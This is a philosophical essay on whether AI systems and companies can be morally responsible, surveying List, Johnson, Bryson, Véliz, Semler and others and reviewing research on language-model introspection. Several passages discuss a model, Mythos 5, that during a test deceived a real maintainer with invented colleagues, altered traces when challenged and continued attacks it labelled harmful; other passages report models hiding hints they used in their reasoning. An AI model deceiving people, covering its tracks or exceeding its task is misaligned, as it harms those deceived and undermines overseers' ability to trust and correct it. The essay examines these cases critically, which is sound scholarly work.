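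List accepts that a gap alone does not make anything responsible, since nobody should blame a hurricane for the damage it does. He first has to show that a company is an agent. He defines an agent as something that has some states representing how things are, others representing how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. He argues that "Microsoft intends to raise its profits" is not just shorthand for what its managers intend, because social scientists cannot explain what companies and states do without attributing goals to them. If our best explanations require something, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe it is real. The pedestrians in a street at a given moment are not an agent, because attributing a common goal to them explains nothing.

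To be responsible, an agent must also meet three conditions, which List assumes to be sufficient as well as necessary:

- *Moral agency.* It can judge which of its options are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- *Knowledge.* It has the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to it.
- *Control.* It has the control it needs to choose between them.

A well-organised company can meet all three conditions. Its ethics committee may find that a practice is wrong, and its board may then stop the practice. Outsiders can challenge the company with reasons and receive reasons in return, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable". List sees nothing in the conditions that only a human or a group of humans could satisfy. He describes companies as artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

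He did not think the systems of 2021 qualified, and he discusses two ways to build one that would. Engineers could write moral rules into it, which would make its conduct easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write down all of morality. They could instead train it on a large number of moral decisions, such as thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response. That might bring it closer to human judgement but would make it harder to verify.

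List proposes that regulators allow an autonomous system in high-stakes settings only if it is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Assets or insurance would guarantee victims compensation. A company that wanted to run driverless taxis would have to show that its cars could make reasonable moral decisions, such as damaging a parked car to avoid a child, or name someone who would answer for whatever they did. Where a system cannot be a responsible agent but people still want to use it, List suggests strict liability for the owner or operator, to stop people from escaping liability by saying that "the algorithm did it".

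If permission depends on a representative taking over the liability, that person can compensate a victim but, as with Johnson's proposal, would not deserve blame just for having agreed to answer for the machine. Only the other way of getting permission, with a system that met List's three conditions, could fill a gap in blame. A regulator might therefore prefer the representative for the victims' sake and never need to decide whether the machine was a moral agent.

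### Companies consist of people

The obvious objection to the comparison is that a company can respond to reasons only because the people in it can. List answers that it does not matter how a company manages to be conversable, as long as it is. Different mechanisms could produce the same capacity in a machine.

He also thinks that machines are in one respect easier to separate from the people behind them than companies are. What a company believes and does depends entirely on what its members believe and do, so people are tempted to reduce its responsibility to theirs. Designers only influence a machine, much as parents influence a child who grows up to be a separate agent. This is a good reason to regard the machine as a distinct agent, but it doesn't settle whether the machine is a moral agent.

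The example of companies does not settle that question either. A board may reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, as in the case of the medical program that two of three managers considered unfit for release. Even there, human beings made every judgement that went into the result. If the ferry company replaced the members of its safety committee, one by one, with software that wrote equally good reports, List would say that nothing essential had changed, provided that the committee still responded to reasons. A critic would say that at some point nobody on it understood what drowning was. The two would disagree about the software, and the fact that companies can be responsible would not help to resolve their disagreement.

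The computer scientist Simon Courtenage develops the objection differently in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (2023). Courtenage agrees that companies can be responsible, but argues that a machine's design determines the values by which it chooses, much as a hidden manipulator might control a person. A company also has a design, in its charter and policies, but its directors have wills of their own and may adopt an environmental policy because they personally care about rivers. Engineers can revise a machine too, but they are not part of it in the way that directors are part of a company.

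The argument depends heavily on the distinction between being part of something and working on it. A director who rewrites a policy and an engineer who retrains a model every month both bring in values from outside the existing design. Formal membership can't justify treating them differently, because a manufacturer could then make its robot responsible by listing the engineer as a component. Courtenage has a better reason for the distinction, which is that a company's decisions consist of its members' decisions, while a machine decides without its engineers. He also concedes that a sufficiently general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible.

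List's comparison fails for anyone who denies that companies are responsible. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List cites, reject the moral responsibility of both robots and groups. For those who accept corporate responsibility, the comparison removes the objection that only an individual human could be responsible. Anyone who holds a particular machine responsible would still have to show that it can judge and answer for itself.

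### Whether language models can report their own states

If a machine's explanations of its conduct were made up, there would be little point in asking for them, and changing its stated reasons might not change what it did. Dennett's privileged position and Pettit's conversability therefore both depend on whether a machine can report its own states accurately. Researchers have been testing this in language models, with mixed results.

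The evidence that Mythos 5 had aims about other people's beliefs is stronger. It might have learned from text the trick of inventing colleagues, as Ashley's dog may have learned to scratch at the door. But it adapted the deception to a particular project and altered the traces after a particular challenge. This is hard to explain without attributing to it the aim of making people believe something false. Dennett asks only whether such attributions are needed to explain and predict behaviour. By his standard this is good evidence of second-order intentionality, though it does not show that the model could report its own reasons.

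In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested models' self-reports at Anthropic using a method called concept injection. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a comparison text, leaving a pattern that represented "all capitals". He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In one run, the model immediately reported something to do with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

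Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. More capable models tended to do better, so the current models that have overtaken them may score higher. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may embellish the rest of what they say about their experience.

In another experiment, on intentions, he put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, and the model then said it had written the word by accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as its own choice. It was apparently consulting a record of its earlier states, not just rereading the text. The result also shows that an experimenter can give a model a false memory of what it intended.

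Lindsey holds that a genuine introspective report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes, by a route internal to the model. The model must also represent that it is in that state before reporting it. Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement, which is the closest to Dennett's idea of having beliefs about one's own beliefs.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such experiments show self-monitoring. They added a condition in which they used the prompt to steer a model towards a concept, without altering its activations directly. Four openly available models often reported an injection anyway, even after being told the difference. The models seem to have detected something unusual without being able to tell whether it came from the prompt or an injection. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude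 models in Lindsey's study because only Anthropic has access to their activations.

They also re-examined studies in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. The models could therefore have succeeded by using patterns in the text, such as whether a sentence described something immoral.

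Other results are equally mixed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that open models often detect an injection but misname the concept. In *Latent Introspection*, a model wrote that no concept had been injected, although its internal signals revealed the injection. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, the model's sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. The information that the recovered concept gave about the injected one rose from 0.62 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) if the nine concepts used were equally common, so the model had some information about what was in its activations, but far from all of it.

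These experiments do not settle whether models meet Dennett's condition, partly because Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard than his by requiring evidence that one state inside the model represents another. Dennett was willing to count a bird that feigns a broken wing as a second-order intentional system even if nothing inside the bird represents the fox's beliefs, but he did not think the bird was responsible for anything. A model's responsibility depends on whether it has better access to its own reasons than an observer has.

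Some apparent successes fail this comparison. One study found that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both explain that models judge their own temperature no better than another model's, so they are probably inferring it from the text alone. A study that trained models to predict their own behaviour provides better evidence, because a model predicted itself better than an equally well-informed outsider did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

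The evidence on whether models can give their real reasons is discouraging. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that when researchers planted hints in a question, models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. The survey also describes experiments from the 1970s in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Dennett's condition therefore cannot require perfect self-knowledge, or no human would meet it. But people do not usually have to check every explanation a colleague gives against a brain scan.

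A regulator who followed List's proposal today would have to make a comparable check on a language model, because a plausible account of its reasons might be made up. Until such checks are reliable, an applicant will find it much easier to name a person or company that accepts liability than to prove that the system can be responsible for its own actions.

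## Views that keep responsibility with people or share it with machines

Some philosophers think a named person or company should answer for a machine's conduct even if the machine could explain itself perfectly. Others reject a purely human account of responsibility but do not want to treat the machine as a moral agent in its own right. They study what people and machines do together, or how machines appear to the people who deal with them.

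### Johnson on the intentions in a machine

Deborah Johnson does not regard computers as morally neutral. As Johnson argued in *Computer systems* (2006), they belong to the moral world because of what people have built into them, but they are not moral agents and never will be. She begins with a traditional account of action, on which behaviour is open to moral judgement only if it meets five conditions:

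1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an *intending to act*.
2. Something happens outwardly, as when the agent moves her body.
3. The internal states cause the outward event and direct it rationally at some state of the world.
4. The event has an outward effect.
5. The effect falls on a patient, which it can help or harm.

A computer that switches off a life-support machine can meet the last four conditions, so whether it is a moral agent depends on the first. Within that condition, Johnson puts most weight on the intention to act. She imagines that John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary. Both believe she is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop, and can see a gun, but only John shoots her. For Johnson, the difference is that John freely formed an intention to act. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious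 but thinks that morality makes no sense without it.

One could reply that some computers that learn are not deterministic either. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether their indeterminism resembles ours in the way that matters. But if nobody can know this, the question remains open, and Johnson is not entitled to conclude that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents.

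Johnson then explains how a computer can matter morally without being an agent. In philosophy, "intentionality" means being directed at something, as a belief about the weather is directed at the weather. Johnson thinks artefacts have a modest intentionality because designers build them to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. When a user starts a search by typing a query, the search engine returns a list of results because its designers built it to do so, although they did not specify a list for every query. A stick also responds predictably when someone pushes it, but nobody designed the stick. Using a computer therefore involves the intentionality of the designer, the artefact and the user, and Johnson wants moral scrutiny of all three.

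Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody else was near it, and neither its designers nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. Still, their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded when the child stepped on it, so it would be a mistake to treat the death like one caused by a falling rock.

Johnson also objects to considering the machine separately, because seeing a computer as a distinct thing means ignoring the people and practices that give it a function. She therefore thinks that any level of abstraction that leaves them out is irrelevant to the question of moral agency. But human beings also depend on others for their language, skills and much of their character, and a court can still judge a thief separately from her teachers.

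### A harm that nobody intended

The claim that a machine is not an agent because people made it is hardest to defend when the machine does something its makers neither wanted nor foresaw. Johnson discusses a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each. The program learns which method works best on each kind of machine, so after a while neither its designer nor its user knows precisely how it gets in. Johnson says this makes no difference, because the program learns in the way its designer told it to, and people who release something they do not fully understand are taking a risk. In her view, the designer, the program and the user "acted as one".

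Earlier in the same paper, however, Johnson says that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee. The two statements are compatible if the designer and the user, like Himmelreich's military commander, are responsible for the risk. They knew the program would break into other people's computers, since that was its purpose.

This makes the worm an easy case, and the landmine is another, because the soldiers who laid it wanted it to kill somebody. In both cases, only the details were outside the control of the people involved. By contrast, AISI wanted Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network, and deceiving a real maintainer served nobody's purpose at AISI or Anthropic. One can say that AISI and Anthropic put the maintainer at risk, but not that they and the model acted as one in the deception. Similarly, a woman who leaves her gate open puts her neighbour's sheep at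 risk, but she and her dog do not act as one when the dog kills the sheep.

The fact that Mythos 5 did something its makers never wanted does not show that it was a moral agent. An exploding boiler does something its makers never wanted too. When a machine departs from its makers' intentions, it may be malfunctioning or acting on intentions of its own, and we can't tell which from how it was made. Suppose chemists could assemble a woman molecule by molecule, with an ordinary brain and ordinary habits of thought. If she stole a car, nobody would excuse her on the grounds that chemists had made her.

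The fact that people made a machine is therefore a good reason to investigate those people, but no reason to deny that the machine is an agent too. Johnson's denial rests on her first condition. To defend it, she would have to show that a computer cannot have mental states or freely form an intention, and the fact that a computer has a manufacturer does not show this.

### Bryson on a status that people assign

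In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people have to decide what moral status a machine ought to have, because they cannot discover it. She assumes that ethics is the set of behaviours that maintains a society, and she points out that people keep rebuilding both their ethical systems and their machines. Her argument does not depend on anything machines lack.

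Bryson defines a moral agent as "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A society could deem a machine responsible, perhaps as a short cut to working out how to distribute responsibility. She also thinks engineers may well be able to build machines with the capacities that moral agency requires. But they have no obligation to, and she sees no coherent reason to create artificial agents that human beings would have to compete with for moral standing.

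Progress in AI does not weaken this argument. If researchers showed that a language model forms intentions, Johnson would have to reconsider, but Bryson would not. Machine learning does not remove people's responsibility either. In a 2010 essay, Bryson pointed out that people determine a robot's goals even when they do so very indirectly, by specifying how it acquires its intelligence.

Taken literally, Bryson's definition has the same problem as Tigard's view of responsibility as a practice. Courts in medieval Europe tried pigs for killing children, and if being deemed responsible is enough for moral agency, those pigs were moral agents. Bryson can reply that the courts made a bad decision, but to explain why, she would need the capacities that her definition leaves out.

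Bryson's advice also assumes that developers can choose a machine's capacities. The ability to predict how people will react to a message helps a model write a tactful email, but it also helps the model deceive a maintainer. A company that wanted only a good assistant might therefore build a machine with many of the capacities that moral agency requires. Bryson could answer that the company should then alter or withdraw the product.

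Gunkel warns that developers may hesitate to release a learning machine if they are held responsible for everything it does. He concedes that this hesitation might be good, since society already demands extensive testing of medicines.

### Joint action and supervision

Johnson gives artefacts a part in human action but reserves agency for people. The philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek considers the artefact's part a form of agency too. He finds three forms of agency in any human action that involves technology: the agency of the person acting, of the designer, and of the artefact that comes between the person and the world. He thinks the artefact's agency depends on the other two but can't be reduced to them. He denies that an artefact has moral agency by itself, but adds that human moral agency is hardly ever purely human.

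Verbeek, in *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, illustrates this with ultrasound scans in pregnancy. A scan that reveals a risk of serious disease gives expectant parents a decision about abortion that earlier generations did not face. The parents still make the decision, but they face it because of the scan. In *Morality in Design*, Verbeek therefore criticises engineering ethics for concentrating on designers' decisions and paying too little attention to the moral significance of the technologies themselves.

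The account works well for parents looking at a scan, because they have a decision for the technology to shape, but less well for an agent that acts by itself for hours. AISI's staff made no decision about the maintainer, so Mythos 5 could not have shaped one.

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson proposes in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008) that responsibility belongs to the "extended agency", the whole combination of people and things that carries out an action. This view does not require a human decision at the centre. If a surgeon operates with a robot that relies on the hospital's network, the extended agency includes the surgeon, the robot and the network. Hanson defends the view by treating moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility.

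The philosopher Ronald Giere objected to that last step. In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, Giere (2008) denies that a thing becomes morally responsible by being causally necessary, even if the consequences of an action are what matters morally. He is surely right, since otherwise frost would be morally responsible for a burst pipe. Hanson would have to say which causes are morally responsible, and the obvious candidates are those that can understand what they are doing.

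In *Beyond the skin bag*, Hanson (2009) was more cautious about machines. He thought it unwise, for the time being, to hold robots and computers responsible by themselves because their mental qualities were uncertain, so he recommended joint responsibility instead. He hoped that people who saw themselves as parts of a larger whole would take better care of the other parts. Gunkel points out that someone still has to decide how much of a joint responsibility belongs to each party.

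In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues also treat a person and the AI she thinks with as one system, but they ask how this affects the person's agency. The AI may extend what she can do as an agent. It may also undermine her autonomy, which may make her less responsible for the result.

Sven Nyholm's account better fits machines that do long tasks unaided. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Nyholm grants that a self-driving car is a limited kind of agent because it pursues a goal, responds to the road and follows rules. But it acts under the authority of people who choose the goal, can take over or stop the car, and revise its software after an accident. Nyholm regards the car and these people as collaborators, and holds the people mainly responsible because they are in charge.

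This account explains how AISI could be responsible for an action that was not its own, as an employer may be for an employee's. It also makes the quality of supervision important, because the power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who is not watching it. The account is less useful when there is no supervisor, as when a trading program keeps running after its owner dies.

### Brey's moral factors

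Verbeek and others broaden the concept of agency to draw attention to what artefacts do. Brey shares this aim but thinks the broader concept hides an important difference. People can argue with a colleague who behaves badly, but they can only rebuild or remove a speed bump. He therefore keeps the word "agent" for beings who can deliberate, and adds a second branch of ethics, *structural ethics*, to study networks of people and things.

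In structural ethics, a *moral factor* is anything that helps to determine a moral outcome. A factor is positive if it helps people keep to a given moral principle and negative if it hinders them. It is intentional if someone meant it to have that effect and accidental otherwise. If the principle is safe driving, a speed bump is a positive intentional factor, and a pothole that happens to slow traffic is a positive accidental one. Oil on the road is a negative factor, which is intentional if someone poured it there on purpose and accidental if not.

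Suppose a city wants its security cameras to respect people's privacy. Brey would examine the cameras, their software, the operators' habits, the rules they follow, and who can enter the room where the footage appears. The aim is to redesign this network. The same analysis can show which people contributed to a bad result and how, and only people bear responsibility for it.

By these definitions, Mythos 5 was an accidental negative factor, because neither its designers nor its users intended the harm it might have done. Oil that leaks from a lorry is in the same category, but Mythos 5, unlike the oil, tidied up the evidence when someone complained. Brey's term *quasi-moral agent* describes a system like Mythos 5 better. It means a machine that can weigh moral considerations and give and receive feedback about its decisions, but lacks free will and cannot feel blame. However, Brey does not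 say how people should treat a quasi-moral agent that has behaved badly.

### Coeckelbergh on appearances

Brey, like Johnson, relies on claims about what machines are like inside. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, observes that people and courts assign blame by how others appear rather than by inspecting their minds. He proposes treating machines the same way. If a machine appears to act freely and to know what it is doing, it has *virtual* moral agency and people may hold it virtually responsible, whatever is going on inside it. Until a machine appears that way, they should blame its users and designers, who then have to show that they were not responsible. In 2009 he thought no existing robot qualified.

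Virtual responsibility justifies only virtual punishment, such as making a robot appear unhappy. Coeckelbergh considers whether this could satisfy people's desire for revenge without hurting anyone. He doubts that it would improve society and suspects it would make society less humane.

The July incident is awkward for anyone who judges by appearances, because Mythos 5 worked by creating false appearances. Coeckelbergh accepts that some perceptions are more adequate than others, and a careful inquiry did expose the model's invented colleagues. But one perception can be more adequate than another only if it fits something better, and that something seems to be the reality he wanted to leave aside.

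He could answer that an inquiry never gets beyond appearances and only replaces a superficial appearance with a better-tested one. That reasonably describes what happened in July. It is less reassuring about a machine that a company has trained to sound remorseful, because further conversation may never reveal whether there is anything behind the remorse. Coeckelbergh himself says that designers can give a machine whatever "mask" they like. A company that hoped to share the blame would have a motive to choose a convincing one.

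### What they would do after July

The table applies each account to the July incident.

| | What went wrong | What someone should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | People released a system whose conduct they did not fully understand. | Examine the training, the model and the test together, and design them better. |
| Bryson | People failed to control a product of their own making. | Make its developer and operator answer for it, and give the model no moral status. |
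| Verbeek | The testers, the designers and the model produced the deception between them. | Study how the model influences its users' choices, and design that influence deliberately. |
| Hanson | The whole combination of people and machines acted badly. | Treat the responsibility as joint, and change how the parts work together. |
| Nyholm | An agent went beyond its task and its supervisors did not stop it. | Give particular people the duty and the means to watch each run and end it. |
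| Brey | The network lacked safeguards against a negative factor. | Redesign the network, and work out which people were responsible for the gaps. |
| Coeckelbergh | That depends on how the model appears to a careful observer. | Blame the testers and designers, unless they can show that they were not responsible or the model convincingly appears to be a moral agent. |

Much of the practical advice overlaps, and AISI promised several of these changes without settling the philosophical question. Bryson, Brey and Coeckelbergh disagree mainly about whom to question and blame afterwards. Bryson and Brey would question and blame only people, while Coeckelbergh would be willing, in the right circumstances, to include the model.

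### Whether machine agency distracts from people

Another reason Johnson refuses to call machines independent moral agents is that she thinks doing so is dangerous. If people disconnect a machine's behaviour from those who built and deployed it, they may come to believe that technology develops by its own logic and that nobody can change its direction. They would then be less likely to examine its design or intervene.

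Floridi again answers that the creator remains responsible too. This is logically consistent, but Johnson worries about where people direct their attention. Floridi and Sanders come close to confirming her fear when they recommend their approach because it makes people less likely to assign responsibility "at any cost".

They can defend the recommendation, however, because a determined search for a guilty human can distract people from those who deserve the blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". After an accident with a complex system, the press and the public tend to blame the nearest human, such as a pilot or a maintenance worker, who may have had very little control over the system, and overlook the people higher up who chose it. Any view that insists on a human culprit carries this danger, but the remedy is to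 look further up the organisation, which does not require calling the machine a moral agent.

Gunkel replies that treating every machine as a tool does not guarantee that anyone is held responsible for what it does, though he says holding current machines solely responsible would go too far. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and was soon posting bigoted messages. The company first blamed users for a coordinated effort to abuse Tay. It later apologised, but in Gunkel's reading it took responsibility only for failing to anticipate the outcome, not for the messages.

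People also pass blame around when no machine is involved. Gunkel mentions the officials at Nuremberg who said they were following orders, and the American leaders who blamed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib on a few soldiers. He uses these cases to show a weakness in views like Hanson's, since each member of a network can blame another. Gunkel holds that people always have to decide who or what is responsible, and that they are responsible for that decision too.

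The July incident gives Floridi and Gunkel a little support. Anthropic accused its model of severe dishonesty and still published an account of how it was improving its alignment and security work. But it was under close public scrutiny at the time, and a company that expected no questions might have stopped at blaming the model. We can't tell from one well-publicised case how often that would happen, so psychologists have begun running experiments on whether people blame humans less when they can blame a machine.

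## Whether moral agency requires consciousness

Many people have a simpler reason for refusing to blame a machine. They think it has no experiences, so there is nobody to blame. Philosophers say that a thing with experiences has *phenomenal consciousness*, meaning that there is something it is like to be that thing. *Sentience* is the narrower property of having experiences that feel good or bad. A creature that saw colours but felt neither pleasure nor pain would be conscious without being sentient.

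The philosopher James Moor distinguishes *explicit ethical agents*, which can identify a moral problem and work out what to do about it, from *full ethical agents*, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Some philosophers think a machine could be an explicit ethical agent without consciousness, while others think nothing could.

### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. The philosopher Carissa Véliz applies the idea to ethics in *Moral zombies* (2021). A moral zombie gives to charity and insults people just as we do, but never feels empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble it in some respects, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to prison and feel nothing about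 it.

Her argument has four premises:

1. Algorithms feel neither pleasure nor pain.
2. Something that cannot feel cannot value anything.
3. Something that does not value anything cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.

It follows that algorithms are not moral agents, and that a zombie would not be one either, however well it behaved.

Véliz does not claim to prove the first premise. She says she could not prove that rocks feel nothing either, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms do feel. Current AI systems behave much more like people than the hiring software of 2021 did, but that does not refute her, since a philosophical zombie would also behave like a person while feeling nothing.

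To support the second premise, Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. She argues that the strain on the woman's arms is an instruction for the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve it and no idea what aching arms feel like. Its "values" could only be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. For the third, she follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. People who are about to hurt someone imagine the pain, remember their own and flinch.

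Some of Véliz's evidence is out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that the software which found poor people to recruit for worthless college courses could not wonder whether this was right. A language model given that task today might object to it, and a user's argument can change what it does. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) say that the best current systems reflect capably on moral questions and act on their reflections. Véliz can reply that such a system still does not *feel* the pull of a reason. But her case then rests entirely on feeling, because she can no longer point to the machine's inflexibility.

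The word "value" is ambiguous here. If valuing something means having feelings about it, the second premise is obviously true, but the third is doubtful. An exhausted nurse may feel nothing and still get up to turn a patient because the patient needs it. If valuing something means consistently giving it weight in one's decisions, even when that requires sacrifice, the third premise is plausible, but Véliz needs a further argument that only feeling beings can do this. Véliz could reply that the nurse's habit grew out of sympathy felt at other times. That is probably true of nurses, but it describes how human beings become moral and does not show that there is no other way.

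### Himma and Powers on what an action requires

Kenneth Himma argues more broadly in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* that every capacity a moral agent needs presupposes consciousness, beginning with the capacity to act. A dog performs acts, he says, but a tree that grows leaves does not, because only intentional beings can act.

A moral agent must also choose freely and know right from wrong. Himma divides this knowledge into four abilities: to understand concepts such as "wrong" and "obligatory", to grasp basic moral principles, to notice which facts make a principle relevant, and to apply it correctly to clear cases. He admits that none of these conditions mentions consciousness. According to Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Himma thinks they presuppose it partly because he takes the concept of deliberation to include conscious reasoning.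 He adds that it makes sense to praise or punish only beings that can feel such things as pride and shame.

The philosopher Thomas Powers agrees with Himma that an action must come from intentional states but denies that these states must be conscious. On his account, a computer is a moral agent if reasons of its own lead it to help or harm a moral patient. A computer that kills a man because of an electrical surge has not acted, but one that kills him because it represents where he is standing and that he is to die may have acted, provided these states are its own and not just meaningful to its programmers.

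Powers, like List, compares the influence of a computer's makers with that of parents to show that the computer's states could be its own. The comparison does not help much in deciding whether agency requires consciousness, because children are conscious. Powers also points out that a book has content without being conscious. But the words in a book have meaning only because people write and read them, so by his own standard they are not the book's reasons.

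### Semler's four capacities

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, offers a fuller defence. Semler imagines that engineers have asked some philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent, and that the only thing they cannot give it is consciousness. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, Semler does not lower the standard. The robot must be able to act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. This takes four capacities, and Semler argues that experience is not necessary for any of them:

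- *Action.* To act intentionally, the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions. A traveller who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it is like to believe this. A teacher can want a marker pen without any feeling of longing.
- *Moral concepts.* The robot would not know pain from the inside. It could still know what causes pain, that people want to avoid it and that causing it is bad, and this is the concept people use when they think about somebody else's pain.
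- *Responsiveness to moral reasons.* The robot must notice morally relevant facts, treat them as counting for or against an action, and decide differently when the facts differ. If the quickest way home would injure a bystander, it has to count the injury against that route. It can learn about the injury from a description as well as from sympathy.
- *Moral understanding.* The robot must be able to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, explain it in its own words and apply the same reason to a similar case. Semler takes this list from the philosopher Alison Hills and argues that every item on it is a kind of reasoning.

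Semler and Véliz disagree most sharply about understanding. Véliz accepts that a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but thinks the person must have felt some pain before. Semler answers that this past experience helps less than it seems to. Having felt ordinary sadness does not enable anyone to understand severe depression, and a depressed friend may well resent the suggestion that it does. People also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although nobody knows what it is like to be one.

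These examples show that understanding can extend far beyond one's own experience, but not that it can begin without any experience. Someone who reads French can work out a good deal of written Catalan, but only because they have already learned a language. Semler concedes that the claim is partly speculative, since nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, and mainly tries to shift the burden of proof.

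It is reasonable to shift the burden of proof. A zombie that had hurt someone could explain why this was wrong and offer compensation. It would lack only the knowledge of how the injury felt. Torturers know how pain feels and use that knowledge to hurt people, so something more than this knowledge must make a person treat another's pain as a reason to stop.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start from John Rawls's idea of a sense of justice, which requires people to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Someone committed to those principles will keep following them even when it no longer suits him. They argue that this reliability is what matters to Rawls, and that a system could have it without feeling anything. By this standard, Mythos 5 was not acting from a commitment to avoid harm, because it often continued an attack it labelled harmful. We can conclude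 this without knowing whether it has experiences.

Reliability alone cannot be enough for moral agency, since a car's alcohol lock is reliable too. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also require the agent to understand the principles and apply them to particular cases, which the lock does not do.

### Vulcans, psychopaths and companies

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) describe a Vulcan, a being like Dennett's Mr Spock that is conscious but has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Véliz's argument would rule out a Vulcan as a moral agent, because she requires the capacity for pleasure and pain. But if a Vulcan doctor worked all night to save strangers because she judged their lives worth saving, it would be hard to deny that she acted for a moral reason. Someone who accepts this has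 rejected Véliz's view, but could still agree with Himma that deliberation must be conscious.

Psychopathy seems to support Véliz's view that moral agency requires sentience. People with psychopathy can be highly intelligent and can report what others consider right and wrong, but they show no real guilt or sympathy, and some philosophers conclude that they are not full moral agents. Since they are sentient, Véliz has to say that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Moral emotions may also be necessary, and only a sentient being can have them. Véliz also cites research in which psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous.

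Semler gives two other explanations. Psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, who understand the rules but lack the motivation to follow them. Or they may fall short because they govern themselves poorly, not because they lack sympathy. Because psychopaths differ from other people in several ways, we cannot tell from their case which difference matters. Tolerating more pain than average is also very different from feeling none.

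Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. If a woman with this condition deliberately broke a friend's finger, we would blame her, because she would know from other people that it hurts. This is hard to reconcile with Véliz's statement that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires experience of pain. Véliz could answer that grief and loneliness had taught the woman enough about suffering in general. That seems right, but the woman would still have learned from other people that breaking a finger hurts, and a machine can also learn from what people say.

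A company does not feel remorse, although its directors may. If List is right that companies can be responsible, then a moral agent need not have feelings *of its own*. Véliz could still say that a moral agent must contain beings that feel, and Semler acknowledges that companies always do. But if a company can depend on its members' feelings, a defender of machines may ask why a robot nurse could not depend on its patients' feelings, by asking them how much something hurts. The best answer is probably Courtenage's point that a company's decisions consist of its members' decisions, whereas the patients would only give the robot information.

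### The epistemic challenge

If Véliz or Himma is right, people cannot tell whether a machine is a moral agent without first knowing whether it is conscious, and there is no agreed way to find that out. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) explains that different theories of consciousness imply different tests, and that it is doubtful whether the tests are legitimate for AI.

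Gudmunsen discusses an argument that turns this ignorance against the requirement itself:

1. People do not know whether other agents are conscious.
2. If they do not know this, their judgements about who is a moral agent cannot depend on who is conscious.
3. If those judgements do not depend on it, consciousness is not a condition of moral agency.

Gudmunsen calls this the epistemic challenge and finds versions of it in Coeckelbergh and in Floridi and Sanders, who set inner states aside as too hard to observe. Himma replies that being a moral agent is different from being recognisable as one. Leonard Dung makes a similar point about moral status by comparing it with water, which would consist of H₂O even if nobody could test for it.

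Gudmunsen answers with an imaginary planet where half of the watery liquid is H₂O and half is something else, and nobody can ever tell them apart. "Water" on that planet would surely mean both liquids. In the same way, if people could never detect consciousness in others, being conscious could not be part of what "moral agent" means.

Gudmunsen accepts, however, that the first premise is false of humans. Humans have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, so it would be bizarre for one person to suppose that no one else was conscious. Gudmunsen therefore limits the argument to non-humans and concludes that they need not be conscious to be moral agents. Gudmunsen thinks a theory of moral agency that cannot classify non-humans is a poor one, just as Newton's physics is a poor theory of very small particles, and that keeping it because it works for humans would be unjustifiably human-centred.

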